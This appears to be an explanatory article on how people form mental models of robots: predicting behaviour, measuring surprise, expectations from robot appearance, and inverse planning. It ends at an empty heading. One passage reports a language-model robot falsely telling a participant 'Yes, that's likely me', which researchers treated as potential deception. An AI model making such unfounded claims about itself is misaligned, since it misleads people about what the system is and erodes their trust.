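# Human mental models of robot behaviour: how people extrapolate from what they have seen

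## What is a mental model of a robot, and how is it measured?

A mental model of a robot is a person's internal picture of the robot, used to explain what it does and predict what it will do next. Most people who live with a robot vacuum cleaner learn roughly how much clutter it will push through before it turns away, and they tidy the floor accordingly. A construction worker who shares a site with a delivery robot also learns to predict what it will do, with more at stake. Hardly any of these people have read the robot's software, so they have to guess how it will behave in new situations from the few they have seen.

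This guessing is extrapolation, which means predicting behaviour in a situation that differs from every one the person has observed. Psychologists, roboticists and researchers in aviation and driving have all studied how people extrapolate, how often they are wrong and what happens when they are. These researchers share a set of ideas, some of which are much older than useful robots.

### Where the idea comes from

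The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its early form in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He proposed that a person thinking about an outside event carries a "small-scale model" of it and runs the model to see what would happen. The mind translates the event into symbols, works on them to reach a result, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. This is how an engineer can know that a bridge will bear a train before it is built. Craik compared the mind to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies to give the height of the tide at a given place. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but it can predict the tide because it works the same way in the respects that matter.

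The theory of mental models took hold in psychology after Philip Johnson-Laird published *Mental Models* in 1983. Until then, according to *What are mental models?*, an introduction on the theory's own website, cognitive scientists assumed that people reason by the laws of symbolic logic. Johnson-Laird argued that people instead imagine the possibilities a description allows and look at what holds in them. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024) explain in *Reasoning about possibilities* that the structure of such a model corresponds as far as possible to the structure of the situation, whereas Craik required only that the two have the same relation between inputs and outputs. Craik's looser requirement is enough for predicting a robot.

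Donald Norman applied the idea to everyday machines. His *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a chapter in another 1983 book, distinguishes a machine from people's models of it. A designer or teacher has a conceptual model, which ought to be accurate, consistent and complete. The user has a mental model, which usually falls short on all three. A researcher studying the user has a model of the user's mental model, and this can also be wrong.

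Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while they thought aloud. They pressed the clear button several times before each new problem, even on calculators that did not need clearing. Most of them had used several calculators and mixed up which feature belonged to which. Some called the extra presses a superstition, but Norman thought the habit was sensible because one rule covered every machine and an extra keystroke took less effort than remembering the differences. He concluded that mental models are incomplete, that people forget parts of them, and that people have little ability to "run" them in their heads. He wrote that a user's model must be functional but need not be technically accurate.

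### A delivery robot on a grid

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed people a simulated robot that carries a package across a grid of squares, some of them muddy. The state is the whole situation at one moment, which here means the positions of the robot, the package and the mud. An action is one thing the robot can do in a given state, such as moving one square left or dropping the package. The robot's policy is the rule that determines its action in every state, whether an engineer wrote it or a machine learned it.

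This policy maximises a reward function, which assigns points to outcomes and penalties. Here the robot gains 26 points for delivering the package, loses 1 for every step and loses a further 3 for entering mud. Suppose the direct route takes six steps and crosses one muddy square. It scores 26 − 6 − 3 = 17. A detour that adds two steps scores 26 − 8 = 18, so the robot goes round the mud. If the mud is wider, so that the detour adds four steps but the direct route still crosses only one muddy square, the detour scores 16 against the direct route's 17, and the robot drives straight through.

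A rollout is one run of the policy from a starting situation to an end. A bystander sees only rollouts, not the scores or what the policy would do on squares the robot never visits. Lee and colleagues count 25,600 different demonstrations even in this toy world, and nobody will watch more than a few.

Someone who has watched only the two-step detour knows that the robot will go two steps out of its way to avoid mud, but not whether it would go four or ten. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) point out in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this person may reasonably expect the robot to take the longer detour too, and will then see it go through the mud.

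The same example shows how a person can be wrong about the mechanism and still predict well. Suppose a neighbour believes that the robot avoids mud because its wheels would stick, when in fact it only loses points for driving through mud. The neighbour still predicts correctly on every street where the detour is short. The mistake shows only where the detour is long and the robot drives through the mud instead, so a neighbour who never sees such a street has no reason to change the theory.

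### Surprise, in bits

When the robot does drive through the mud, the neighbour's surprise has a size. The usual formula takes the probability *P* that the person gave to what then happened, and computes

surprise = −log₂ *P*

in units of bits. An action that the person expected at 90% carries 0.15 bits. At 50% it carries exactly 1 bit, and at 10% it carries 3.3. Every halving of the probability adds one bit. So if the neighbour was 90% sure of a detour and left 10% for the direct route, the direct route brings 3.3 bits, while a passer-by who thought it a toss-up gets 1 bit from the very same rollout. Surprise depends on the observer as much as on the robot. It can also change for one observer from one day to the next, a point that Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, take over from earlier work on attention.

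The formula needs a probability, and the result depends on whose probability is used. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues, who work for the self-driving car company Waymo, wanted to detect surprising manoeuvres in real traffic, such as a car suddenly cutting in. They had no access to what nearby drivers expected, so they used a machine-learned model, trained on a large amount of traffic data, that forecast where each vehicle would be a moment later. Their measure therefore shows how unusual the cut-in was compared with ordinary driving. A particular driver who had noticed the other car drifting may have expected it.

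*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) counted 18 mathematical definitions of surprise in psychology and neuroscience and found no consensus among researchers. Some measure how improbable an observation is, and others, such as Bayesian surprise, measure how much it changes the observer's beliefs. The two kinds can give different results. If someone knows that a coin is fair, each toss gives 1 bit of surprise when measured by its improbability, but it doesn't change their beliefs about the coin.

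A robot may also have two equally short routes to choose from. Even a perfectly informed observer can then give each only a 50% probability, so either choice counts as somewhat surprising even though both are reasonable. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), a paper on computer models of how people infer one another's thoughts, raises this problem and tries a second measure, which compares the probability of the observed action with that of the most likely one. In a tie the difference is zero. This measure takes more computation, because the probability of the most likely action must also be calculated each time. For a single robot action with one clearly expected alternative, the logarithm of the action's probability is enough.

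### Testing what people predict, and asking them why

Researchers can't observe a mental model, so they infer it from what people do and report. The most direct method is the prediction test, in which a person predicts the robot's action or success in an unseen case and the researcher scores the answer. In the 2021 experiments by Lee and colleagues, participants watched demonstrations online and then predicted a simulated robot's path in new grids.

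A score on such a test is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the cases were, because a high average may only show that the experimenter chose easy ones. On a grid with no mud near the route, everyone predicts the straight path, even people whose model of the robot is badly wrong. If avoiding the mud takes a four-step detour, people who think the penalty for mud is about 3 points will predict a different path from those who think it is 10. In Lee and colleagues' measure of difficulty, a case is easy if many different reward functions would produce the same path, and hard if only a narrow range would. Their participants did well on the easy cases, worse on the medium ones and worst on the hard ones.

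Researchers can also ask people to explain how the system works. The best evidence on how explanations relate to predictions comes from a study of social media feeds. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,250 people to one of 25 ranking algorithms. Participants looked at a ranked feed of political posts, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two unseen posts the algorithm would rank higher. They also described the rule they thought it followed, and the researchers graded how well each description matched the actual rule.

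On average, the two measures agreed. People whose description fully matched the real rule predicted 97.5% of pairs correctly, and people whose description was completely wrong predicted 55%, where guessing gives 50%. But 8% of all participants scored 80% or better with a description that matched the rule weakly or not at all. One of them ranked the post with fewer words higher and got 87% right. The algorithm used likes, retweets and views, but length happened to correlate with its ranking in those posts.

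Like the neighbour's sticky-wheels theory, the short-post rule was functional in Norman's sense for posts like the ones in the experiment, but it would fail where long posts do well. A prediction test catches that kind of error only if it includes cases where the wrong theory and the right one disagree. An explanation can reveal it earlier, since the experimenter can see that the person is looking at the wrong thing. But many participants listed features (views, dates, whether the post mentioned a politician) without explaining how they combined, and a theory that loose fits nearly any outcome.

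### Why a trust rating is not enough

Trust is a person's belief, right or wrong, that a system will do a given task successfully. Trust ratings are easy to collect and useful, because people decide whether to use a robot partly based on trust. But they are a poor substitute for a prediction test.

Suppose two people each rate their trust in the delivery robot at six out of seven. One expects it to drive through the wide mud and the other expects it to go round. Both are right that the package will arrive, but the one who expects a detour may step aside into the direct route and be surprised when the robot comes that way. The rating covers the outcome but not the path. It also combines many situations into one number, so too much trust in one can hide too little in another. Someone with low trust can still have an excellent mental model. For example, a mechanic who knows exactly which ramp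 will stop the robot may give it a low rating and still predict its behaviour accurately.

People can judge their own accuracy to some extent. In the grid experiments, participants' confidence fell along with their performance as the cases got harder. But Popowski and colleagues found that some people were too confident in wrong theories pieced together from fragments, and suspect that such theories last because nobody tests them as a whole. Both findings concern confidence in one's own predictions, which is related to, but distinct from, trust in a system. They suggest that self-reported confidence can help identify hard cases but cannot establish who is right.

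### Reading the model from the person's own moves

All these methods interrupt people with questions. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tried to infer people's beliefs from their movements instead. They reasoned that people who walk past a robot arm will give it more room if they think it might swing out, so the path they choose shows what they believe. They recruited 102 people online to steer a character across a grid, past a virtual robot, to a goal on the far side. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for the participant's starting square, or chased the participant. Before each set of trials, the researchers told participants which behaviour to expect, gave them a practice run, and repeated the description until they could predict the robot's next move. The researchers therefore knew what each person believed and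 could check their method against it.

For each of the four possible beliefs, the method calculates how good every available move would look to someone who held it, with points for reaching the goal and a small penalty for each move. It assumes that people usually, though not always, pick the moves that look better. It then selects the belief that makes the person's actual moves most probable. This is inverse planning applied to the person, which means inferring what lies behind their actions by assuming that they act sensibly.

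Brooks and Szafir used 10 participants to tune the scores and tested the method on the other 92. It picked the right belief 45.2% of the time, against 25% for chance, and the right belief was among its top two guesses 78.5% of the time, against 50% for chance. It mostly confused the stationary robot with the one heading for a fixed square, and the random robot with the chaser. A person can safely pass close to either robot in the first pair but should keep clear of either in the second. So people's moves mainly showed whether they thought it was safe to get close, presumably because nothing else about the robot mattered for getting across. Brooks and Szafir had also hoped that estimating the belief would help them guess which of three goals a person was heading for, but it made no real difference.

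These conditions were favourable because each participant held one of four beliefs that the researchers had chosen in advance, and the method assumed that the belief stayed fixed during a trial. Outside the laboratory, a person may hold a belief that the researchers didn't anticipate, and may change their mind while watching the robot. The obvious alternative is to simulate how someone's belief develops as they watch, but as Brooks and Szafir note, that requires knowing the belief they started with. Psychologists call this a prior expectation, and people usually have one before they meet a robot.

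## What do people expect of a robot before they see it act?

People who meet a delivery robot for the first time form quite detailed expectations of it before they see it act. They draw on its looks, perhaps its voice, whatever the company or a neighbour has told them, and a lifetime of dealing with people and machines. *Humans vs. Robots*, a paper on how people use pointing gestures, sorts such expectations into those about an agent's abilities, its intentions and its role, and warns that what people have learned to expect of one another may not hold for robots.

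Researchers use the term "expectation discrepancy" for the mismatch between what people expect of a robot and what it can do. In *Expecting the Expected*, Berzuk, Simon and Young (2025) point out that designers have ways to reduce this mismatch but have lacked a systematic way to work out what people will expect of a given robot, and why.

### Reading a robot's body

People expect a robot with something that looks like eyes to see them, and a robot with an arm to point or pick things up, according to *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* (2025), a review of research on conversation with robots. People may also infer abilities they have no direct sign of. For *Bot Appétit! Exploring how Robot Morphology Shapes Perceived Affordances* (2025), researchers asked people to imagine working with robots of various shapes in a virtual-reality kitchen. From this, they hypothesized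 that people infer a robot's senses from what its body looks able to do. If so, someone who sees a hand fit for holding a knife would also expect the robot to notice where the knife is. The study was exploratory and its robots never moved, so this is still a guess.

People infer different abilities from different parts of a robot's body. *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, by Malle, Fischer and colleagues, reports that arms, fingers and a torso lead people to expect a robot to perceive, learn and communicate, while skin, eyelashes and clothes lead them to expect feelings and a sense of right and wrong. People also infer one ability from another, but a robot that greets someone with "Hi, how are you?" may be unable to answer the same question, and a robot that tutors a child well may not notice that the child is choking. In humans these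 abilities occur together, so it is hard to imagine one without the other.

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, found that a robot hardly has to look human at all before people talk about it as if it had a mind. They showed 180 people in Britain a picture of one of three robots, 60 people to each. In a database that scores robots for human likeness out of 100, Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has an arm with a gripper, scores about 10, the humanoid Nao about 46, and Nadine, which looks like a woman, about 97. Participants read that the robot worked on its own around the house, then wrote the explanation they would expect it to give for each of ten actions. Kopecka and Such counted how many explanations relied on a mental capacity, as in "The robot wants to look after the user's health", and how many relied on something like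 a program, a sensor or a regular mealtime.

Mental explanations made up 64% of the total for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The trend is weak (a correlation of 0.18), and most of the rise comes between the Toyota robot and Nao. The Toyota robot drew more answers about scanning and sensors, and Kopecka and Such suspect that people use such words to acknowledge that a machine reacts to its surroundings without treating it as a person. People credited the robots with perceiving, knowing and wanting things, but of 1,800 answers, only four mentioned a feeling and two a choice between alternatives.

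The high baseline may come partly from the set-up. Kopecka and Such introduced every robot as autonomous, which implies some ability to perceive and plan, and then asked "Why did the robot do it?" That question is hard to answer about a household helper without mentioning a purpose.

### Explaining a machine by what it wants

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of thinking the intentional stance. Someone who takes it explains and predicts behaviour by the beliefs and desires that would make sense of it, while someone who takes the design stance predicts from how the thing was built or programmed. A person who takes the intentional stance toward a robot vacuum cleaner expects it to turn left because they think it wants to return to its dock and believes the dock is in the hall. The prediction is the same whether or not the vacuum cleaner really has beliefs, and whether the person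 means these words literally or as shorthand.

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) designed a questionnaire, presented in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, to measure how readily people treat a robot as though it had a mind. But people's answers may differ from their intuitive reactions. According to *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, people may intuitively treat a robot as though it had a mind, yet often say it is a machine that somebody programmed. Kopecka and Such use this difference to explain why an earlier study, which asked people outright about robots' minds, found that a robot had to look fairly human before people credited it with one. *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, a systematic review by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, found that researchers describe and study the phenomenon in quite different ways, which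 makes their results hard to combine.

In *Thinking About Thinking in Computers, Robots, and People*, Levin, Saylor and colleagues studied beliefs about minds indirectly, by teaching people an invented fact about one kind of thing and looking at how far they extended it to others. In the first experiment, 23 students read facts, some about a man called John and others about a Dell personal computer. One was that John's brain groups memories by time using a "regression-based principle". The students then judged whether the same was true of other things, including another person, a robot and a computer. The table shows how often they extended facts about mental processes.

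| Students learned the fact about | Extended it to a person | Extended it to a computer | Extended it to a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| a person | 78% | 52% | 37% |
| a computer | 43% | 80% | 52% |

Students thus treated the robot more like a computer than like a person. They also distinguished between kinds of mental process, extending 64% of facts about plain information handling, such as memory, from John to the computer, but only 39% of facts about working out what somebody else wants or believes. These answers can be compatible with the mental explanations that Kopecka and Such collected, because the questions were different. Someone can think that a robot works like a computer inside and still find it natural to explain its trip to the shops by an empty fridge.

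In the second experiment, 33 people each read about a man, a computer with a camera and a lifting device, or a robot with a head, arms and legs, and predicted what it would do. In one scenario, the agent reaches for one of two objects, which then swap places. Someone who thinks the agent was after the object will expect it to reach for the object's new place, while someone who thinks it was repeating a movement will expect it to reach for the old one. Over six such scenarios, people made the goal-based prediction 59% of the time for the man, 38% for the computer and 45% for the robot.

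In each of the six scenarios, the robot's figure was either above those of both the man and the computer or below both, a pattern its average doesn't show. Levin and colleagues concluded that people have a settled theory of persons and another of computers, but make up their minds about robots case by case. That may be right, but only 12 people judged the robot, so one person's answer moved its figure in any scenario by about eight percentage points. The researchers also worded the descriptions differently, using the language of goals for the man and the robot and more mechanical terms for the computer.

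### Origins, roles and names

People can expect different things of robots with identical bodies. In *Human Mental Models of Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Lau and colleagues (2005) showed 60 students in Hong Kong a video of a robot talking with an experimenter. Half heard it speak Cantonese and learned that a Hong Kong university had built it. The other half heard it speak English and learned that it came from a university in New York. The students then estimated how likely the robot was to recognise each of 14 landmarks in the two cities, some famous and some obscure.

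Nobody had told the participants what the robot knew about landmarks. They estimated an 83% chance that the Hong Kong robot would recognise sights familiar only to people in Hong Kong, against 64% for the New York robot. But they rated the two robots about equally on sights familiar only to New Yorkers (58% for the New York robot and 57% for the Hong Kong robot). A repeat with 48 students found the same pattern, with a gap of 11 points for the Hong Kong sights and almost none for the New York ones. Lee, Lau and colleagues did not ask the students how they had reasoned. The students may have imagined engineers loading a local database, or the robot picking up place names along with the language.

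The students used their knowledge of people. Their estimates followed those that other Hong Kong students had given for people in an earlier study, with correlations of 0.85 for the Hong Kong robot and 0.76 for the New York one. The robot estimates were higher overall, so the students expected the robot to know what a person from the same place would know, and more. The researchers had told them that the robot understood 18 languages, which may have raised the estimates.

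Telling people a robot's role changes how they interpret the same movements. In one experiment with 120 observers, some were told that a robot was a security guard, some that it was a groundskeeper, and the rest nothing about its job. They then watched it act as one or the other. Those told the right role interpreted its movements more accurately than those told nothing. Being told the wrong role made some observers less accurate, but they remained sure of their interpretation. The loss of accuracy seemed to depend on how easily the wrong role could explain what the robot did. For instance, either a guard or a groundskeeper might move slowly along a hedge.

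Names have had mixed effects on what people expect of robots. In their first experiment, Levin and colleagues told half of the students that the robot was called OSCAR and that its goal was to work productively with people. They told the other half that it was SOCAR, an industrial robot for handling materials. This made little consistent difference to the students' answers. Product names that describe a job may matter more. Malle and colleagues contrast Tesla's "Autopilot" with other carmakers' more modest names, such as "Traffic Jam Assist", and cite a study in which people overestimated Tesla's cars more than those of comparable brands. Car brands differ in more than their names, though, and Tesla's publicity may account for some of the effect.

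### Guessing what a robot can see

People's predictions about a robot often depend on what they think it has perceived. A pedestrian will keep walking if they think a delivery robot has seen them and stop if they think it hasn't. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, describe a case from their earlier work in which a person asked a robot to pass a cup that was at the far end of a table, outside the robot's view. Participants assumed the robot had seen the cup, because a person in its place would have, and wanted an explanation when it failed to hand the cup over.

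The humanoid robot Pepper has a camera that covers 54.4 degrees from side to side, while a person sees more than 180. One metre away, Pepper sees a strip only about a metre wide. Wang and colleagues had 41 people build a model aeroplane with parts and tools on a table in front of Pepper. For each item, they judged whether Pepper could see it. If they thought so, they asked Pepper to hand it over, and otherwise they chose to fetch it themselves. With no help they were right 66% of the time, which the researchers could not establish was better than guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 5.7 out of 7.

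The Sally-Anne task is a standard test of whether someone can keep track of what another person knows. A child hears that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and that Anne then moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. Adults know that she will look in the basket, because she didn't see Anne move the marble. *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) put a robot in Sally's place, and some adults failed. They weren't necessarily mistaken, because people know the limits of human senses, but a robot might have a camera in the next room or a sensor on the marble.

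Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, call this difficulty the perceptual belief problem. They studied it in four experiments with 155 people, who watched videos of the robot Pepper with a ball in one of two baskets. Someone drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the other basket. An experimenter then asked the robot where the ball was, and it answered by pointing. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms viewers glanced at before it pointed, and these glances showed where they expected it to point.

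When the curtain was opaque, 11 of 13 glances went to the arm on the side of the old basket, so most viewers assumed that Pepper could not see through cloth. With a transparent shower curtain, 4 of 10 glances went to the side of the old basket and 6 to the side of the new one. Viewers apparently didn't know whether Pepper could see through clear plastic, although 10 glances could reveal only a very strong tendency. Only about 38% of participants gave a usable glance on each trial.

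The second experiment used an opaque curtain and baskets that made distinctive noises, so a person behind the curtain would have heard the ball move. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that everyone expected Pepper to infer the move from the sound. However, they report that all eight glances went to the left arm, which in the paper's coding means that the robot had not heard the move. One of these statements must be a mistake, and the result is not reliable until someone finds out which.

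In the third experiment the robot behaved as no human would, pointing to the right basket despite the opaque curtain or to the wrong one despite the transparent curtain. Viewers predicted this 26% of the time on the first trial, 64% on the second, and about 70% on the third to fifth. The ball alternated between the baskets, so viewers could have done well on the later trials by noticing that the robot switched arms every time. They could not have noticed this pattern after one observation, so the jump on the second trial is better evidence that they revised their idea of what the robot could see.

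It is unclear how much it helps to tell people what a robot can do. In the fourth experiment, half of the viewers read a notice before each video, for example that the robot could see through things that are opaque to humans. They predicted correctly 63% of the time, against 44% for viewers who had read nothing. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information may not help much. But the results fit a moderate benefit equally well, and the notice made a clear difference for the opaque curtain alone. Malle and colleagues also doubt that telling people helps, because hardly anyone reads manuals and because eyes, speech and self-propelled movement prompt people to see a mind whatever they have been told. They mention a study in which people took the visual perspective of a very human-like robot even after learning that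 it was a wax figure.

Wang and colleagues had more success by showing people the robot's field of view. Their participants wore augmented-reality headsets. With virtual blocks on the table at the edges of Pepper's view, they judged what it could see with 95% accuracy. With panels running from the robot's eyes to the table, accuracy was 81%, because some participants mistook the panels for beams of light and thought Pepper could see only what lay inside them. With small blocks beside the eyes, accuracy was 71%. Participants were about equally confident with every design and with none, so they could not tell from their own confidence that they had misjudged the robot's view.

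### Should a robot look like a person?

Those who build human-like robots argue that people already know how to deal with other people, so they can use those skills, without training, with a robot that turns its head toward a speaker and gestures with its hands. They also argue that such a robot fits into homes and offices without getting in the way. Some evidence suggests that people like these robots, too. *Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots* (2026), by the engineers behind the humanoid ergoCub, reports that participants found ergoCub more acceptable than Baxter, a widely used factory robot that consistently came last. The paper credits ergoCub's human form and its ability to walk. But acceptability ratings, like trust ratings, do not show whether people can predict what a robot will do.

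Malle and colleagues worry about social cues in robots because these cues work on people. When a person follows someone's gaze, it shows that they are paying attention and have understood. A simple algorithm can make a robot's eyes follow a gaze without any understanding, but people draw the same conclusion about the robot. They may then trust it with a task it can't do, and find out too late. Malle and colleagues refer to the designer Dieter Rams, who held that honest design does not make a product seem more capable than it is.

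Malle and colleagues' main example compares Pepper with the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The Roomba had one job from the start, and owners could correct any wrong idea of it by watching it clean. Each new model added a little, such as spoken error messages in place of beeps, so owners had little to relearn. Pepper arrived with a head, hands and eyes that seemed to follow people, and its marketing mentioned an "emotional engine", although the robot had no internal model of emotion. Malle and colleagues would have started with a plainer body and a working ability to follow a gaze, then added human features only as the robot gained the matching abilities. They call this general principle restrained design.

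They admit that small steps do not always keep expectations in line. Carmakers have added automation gradually, but at some point drivers switch from seeing themselves as drivers with help to seeing themselves as passengers, who read or take naps. No one is then ready to take over on the occasions when the car still needs a driver.

Since Malle and colleagues wrote, language models have given robots some of the abilities they lacked. Robots that ask how you are but cannot answer the same question are no longer typical. *See You Later, Alligator* (2025) describes people working with a robot that made small talk using a language model. One participant mentioned some lost holiday photos and found the robot's reply empathetic and "really intelligent". Another felt bad about ending the chat when the task was done. When a third asked whether it was the robot they often passed in another building,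 it answered "Yes, that's likely me." The researchers treat such replies as potential deception and advise telling participants afterwards that the robot's answers may be inaccurate. Better conversation has brought robots closer to what people expect of them, but it may also create new false expectations, because people now have more reason to believe what a robot tells them about itself.

One of Wang and colleagues' designs suggests that human features need not mislead people. They used the headset to give Pepper deeper eye sockets, with rims placed to block exactly what its camera could not see. People then judged its view correctly 85% of the time, up from 66%. Wang and colleagues think this worked because people could imagine looking out of such sockets themselves. The sockets were as human as Pepper's original eyes, but they matched the robot's real limits. *Humanoid Factors* (2026),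 a set of design principles for humanoids, also emphasizes matching appearance to ability. It warns that people may lose interest in a robot whose social skills fall short of its looks, or rely too much on one whose skills exceed them.

None of these studies had people predict the same behaviour from a human-like robot and a plain one, the comparison most needed to settle the dispute. The dispute may also matter less over time. According to *Humanoid Factors*, how a robot moves, including its smoothness, pace and hesitations, often overrides what people expected from its looks, and their expectations then converge on what they see it do repeatedly.

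## How do people work out a robot's rule from a few examples?

Watching a robot gives people better evidence about it than its appearance does, but they still have to extrapolate. For example, a neighbour who has seen the delivery robot encounter mud on two streets may have to guess what it will do on a third, where the detour is longer.

The neighbour could make that guess in at least three ways. They could work out the robot's goal and predict how it would pursue that goal on the new street. They could remember the street most like the new one and expect the robot to behave the same way. Or they could sum up what they have seen in a short rule, such as "it goes round mud when the way round is short", and apply it. These methods can give different predictions from the same two rollouts.

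### From actions to goals

Brooks and Szafir used inverse planning to infer people's beliefs from their movements, and people may use it themselves to infer a robot's goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out the mathematics. Their observer works backwards from an agent's route to its goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

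The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how likely the observer thought a goal was before the agent moved. The term before it is how likely the agent would be to move as it did if it had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every possible goal, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

The agent can make mistakes, and a number called β sets how much more likely good moves are than bad ones. With a high β the agent nearly always takes the best route, and with a low β it wanders. To predict what the agent will do next, the observer works out what it would do under each goal and weights the answers by how probable the goals now are:

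P(new actions | actions, environment) = Σ P(new actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | actions, environment)

where the sum runs over all the goals.

The neighbour can use the same method on the delivery robot. Its destination is obvious, so the neighbour has to work out how many points it loses for mud. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives this version of the formula, replacing the goal with the parameters of a reward function. The paper's formula is for a robot working out what a person wants, but the arithmetic is the same when a person watches a robot.

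Suppose the neighbour knows that the robot loses a point for each step, and thinks it equally likely that the robot loses a further 1, 3 or 10 points for crossing a muddy square. On a narrow lane, the direct route takes six steps and crosses one muddy square, and the way round takes eight steps. The robot goes round. With β set to 1, a robot that loses 10 points for mud would almost certainly do this, because going round saves it 8 points. A robot that loses 3 points for mud would save one point and go round 73% of the time. A robot that loses only 1 point for mud would be a point worse off going round, and would do so 27% of the time. A few days later the robot meets a muddy square in a wide yard, where the way round adds four steps, and drives straight through.

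| Penalty for mud | Before watching | After the robot goes round on the lane | After it also drives through in the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| 3 points | 33% | 37% | 67% |
| 10 points | 33% | 50% | 0.3% |

After the lane, the neighbour favours the highest penalty, because a robot with that penalty would be the most certain to go round. The yard makes that penalty very unlikely. For a street with one muddy square and a detour that adds six steps, the formula now gives a 96% chance that the robot will drive through, compared with 49% after the lane alone.

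### Which rewards fit what the robot did?

A neighbour who assumes that the robot never makes mistakes does not need the probabilities. On the lane, the robot took two extra steps to avoid one muddy square, so the penalty for mud must be at least 2 points. In the yard, it drove through mud rather than take four extra steps, so the penalty must be at most 4 points. Any penalty in this range, and no other, would have produced both rollouts. The range is the set of reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour.

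Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, define such a set for an agent's whole policy and call it the "behavioral equivalence class". They describe a reward function by the weight it gives to each feature of a situation, such as a step or a muddy square. For every choice the agent makes, the weights must score the option it took at least as high as each option it passed up. If *m* is the penalty for mud, the lane gives −8 ≥ −6 − *m*, so *m* is at least 2. The yard gives −6 − *m* ≥ −10, so *m* is at most 4.

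On a grid, a detour always adds an even number of steps, so these two rollouts are enough to predict, except in exact ties, what the robot will do on any street with a single muddy square. They aren't enough to predict what it will do when there are three muddy squares and the detour adds eight steps. If the penalty is 2.5 points per muddy square, the mud totals 7.5 points and the robot drives through, but if the penalty is 3.5 points, the mud totals 10.5 and the robot goes round. Watching the robot cross more single muddy squares would not help the neighbour predict which it will do.

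The table gives a 32% chance that the penalty is 1 point, which is outside the range the conditions allow, because a robot that sometimes errs might have gone round on the lane by mistake. The two methods agree more closely when the neighbour assumes a higher β.

### Evidence that people infer goals

Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which infants aged six to twelve months watched a simple shape move towards a target. When the surroundings changed, the infants expected the shape to take the most efficient route to the same target, even if it had never taken that route before.

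Baker and colleagues showed 16 adults a dot moving through a maze with three possible destinations, A, B and C, and paused it along the way to ask how likely each destination was. In some mazes a solid wall blocked the middle, and in others the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the dot went round a solid wall, people judged A and B about equally likely. When it went round a wall with a gap, they judged B less likely, since a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The dot made the same movements in both cases, so people must have been considering the route it did not take.

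A simpler strategy is to assume that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards. Its predictions matched people's ratings almost as well overall, with a correlation of 0.96, against 0.97 for the best inverse-planning model. The two usually give the same answer, but they differ when the latest move fits A and B equally well and the earlier route favoured A. In those cases people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the inverse-planning model predicted, while the simpler strategy predicted about equal ratings.

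Another of their experiments comes closest to the task of predicting a robot, because it asked about new situations. Twenty-three people watched an agent travel to a marked target up to four times, then judged which of two routes it would take from a starting point they had not seen it use. Sometimes the agent detoured through the same empty square from several starting points, with no obstacle to explain it. People inferred that it wanted to visit that square and predicted that it would detour there from the new starting point too. They were more confident when the detour was long and when they had seen it more often. When a wall explained the detour, they expected the agent to go straight to the target.

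A model that allowed for one stop on the way matched these judgements closely (correlation 0.96). A model in which the agent's only goal was to reach the target always predicted the direct route, and its correlation was about zero. Models in which the agent could change its mind at any moment reached 0.54. They could fit every detour after the fact, but then predicted more arbitrary changes of mind later.

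However, the set-up favoured goal inference. Baker and colleagues told participants that they were watching intelligent aliens, whereas a person who meets a robot has to decide whether it is intelligent. The mazes were also small enough to take in at a glance. A close fit shows that people's ratings rise and fall with the model's, which could happen even if people don't apply Bayes' rule in their heads.

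### Copying the nearest case

In similarity-based prediction, the observer finds the remembered situation most like the new one and predicts the same action, without needing a theory of the robot's goals. The psychologists Medin and Shaffer proposed in 1978 that people classify new objects this way, by comparing them with examples they remember, and Lage and colleagues based their model of a similarity-based observer on that idea. Their model links every situation to the others, with stronger links between more similar ones, and spreads the known actions along the links until every situation has a predicted action.

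Predicting from appearance can go wrong on the street where the way round adds six steps. Suppose the street is another narrow lane, with hedges on both sides and one muddy square in the middle. It looks like the lane where the robot went round, and nothing like the yard. A neighbour would therefore predict that the robot will go round again, but it drives through the mud.

But similarity-based prediction would have succeeded if the neighbour had compared the lengths of the detours, since six steps is closer to four than to two. The method's success therefore depends heavily on which features the observer compares, and it gives no way to tell which ones matter. Its advantage is that it requires no planning, so a neighbour who doesn't know what the robot loses points for, or what its actions lead to, can still remember that it went round on a lane like this one.

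### Following a script

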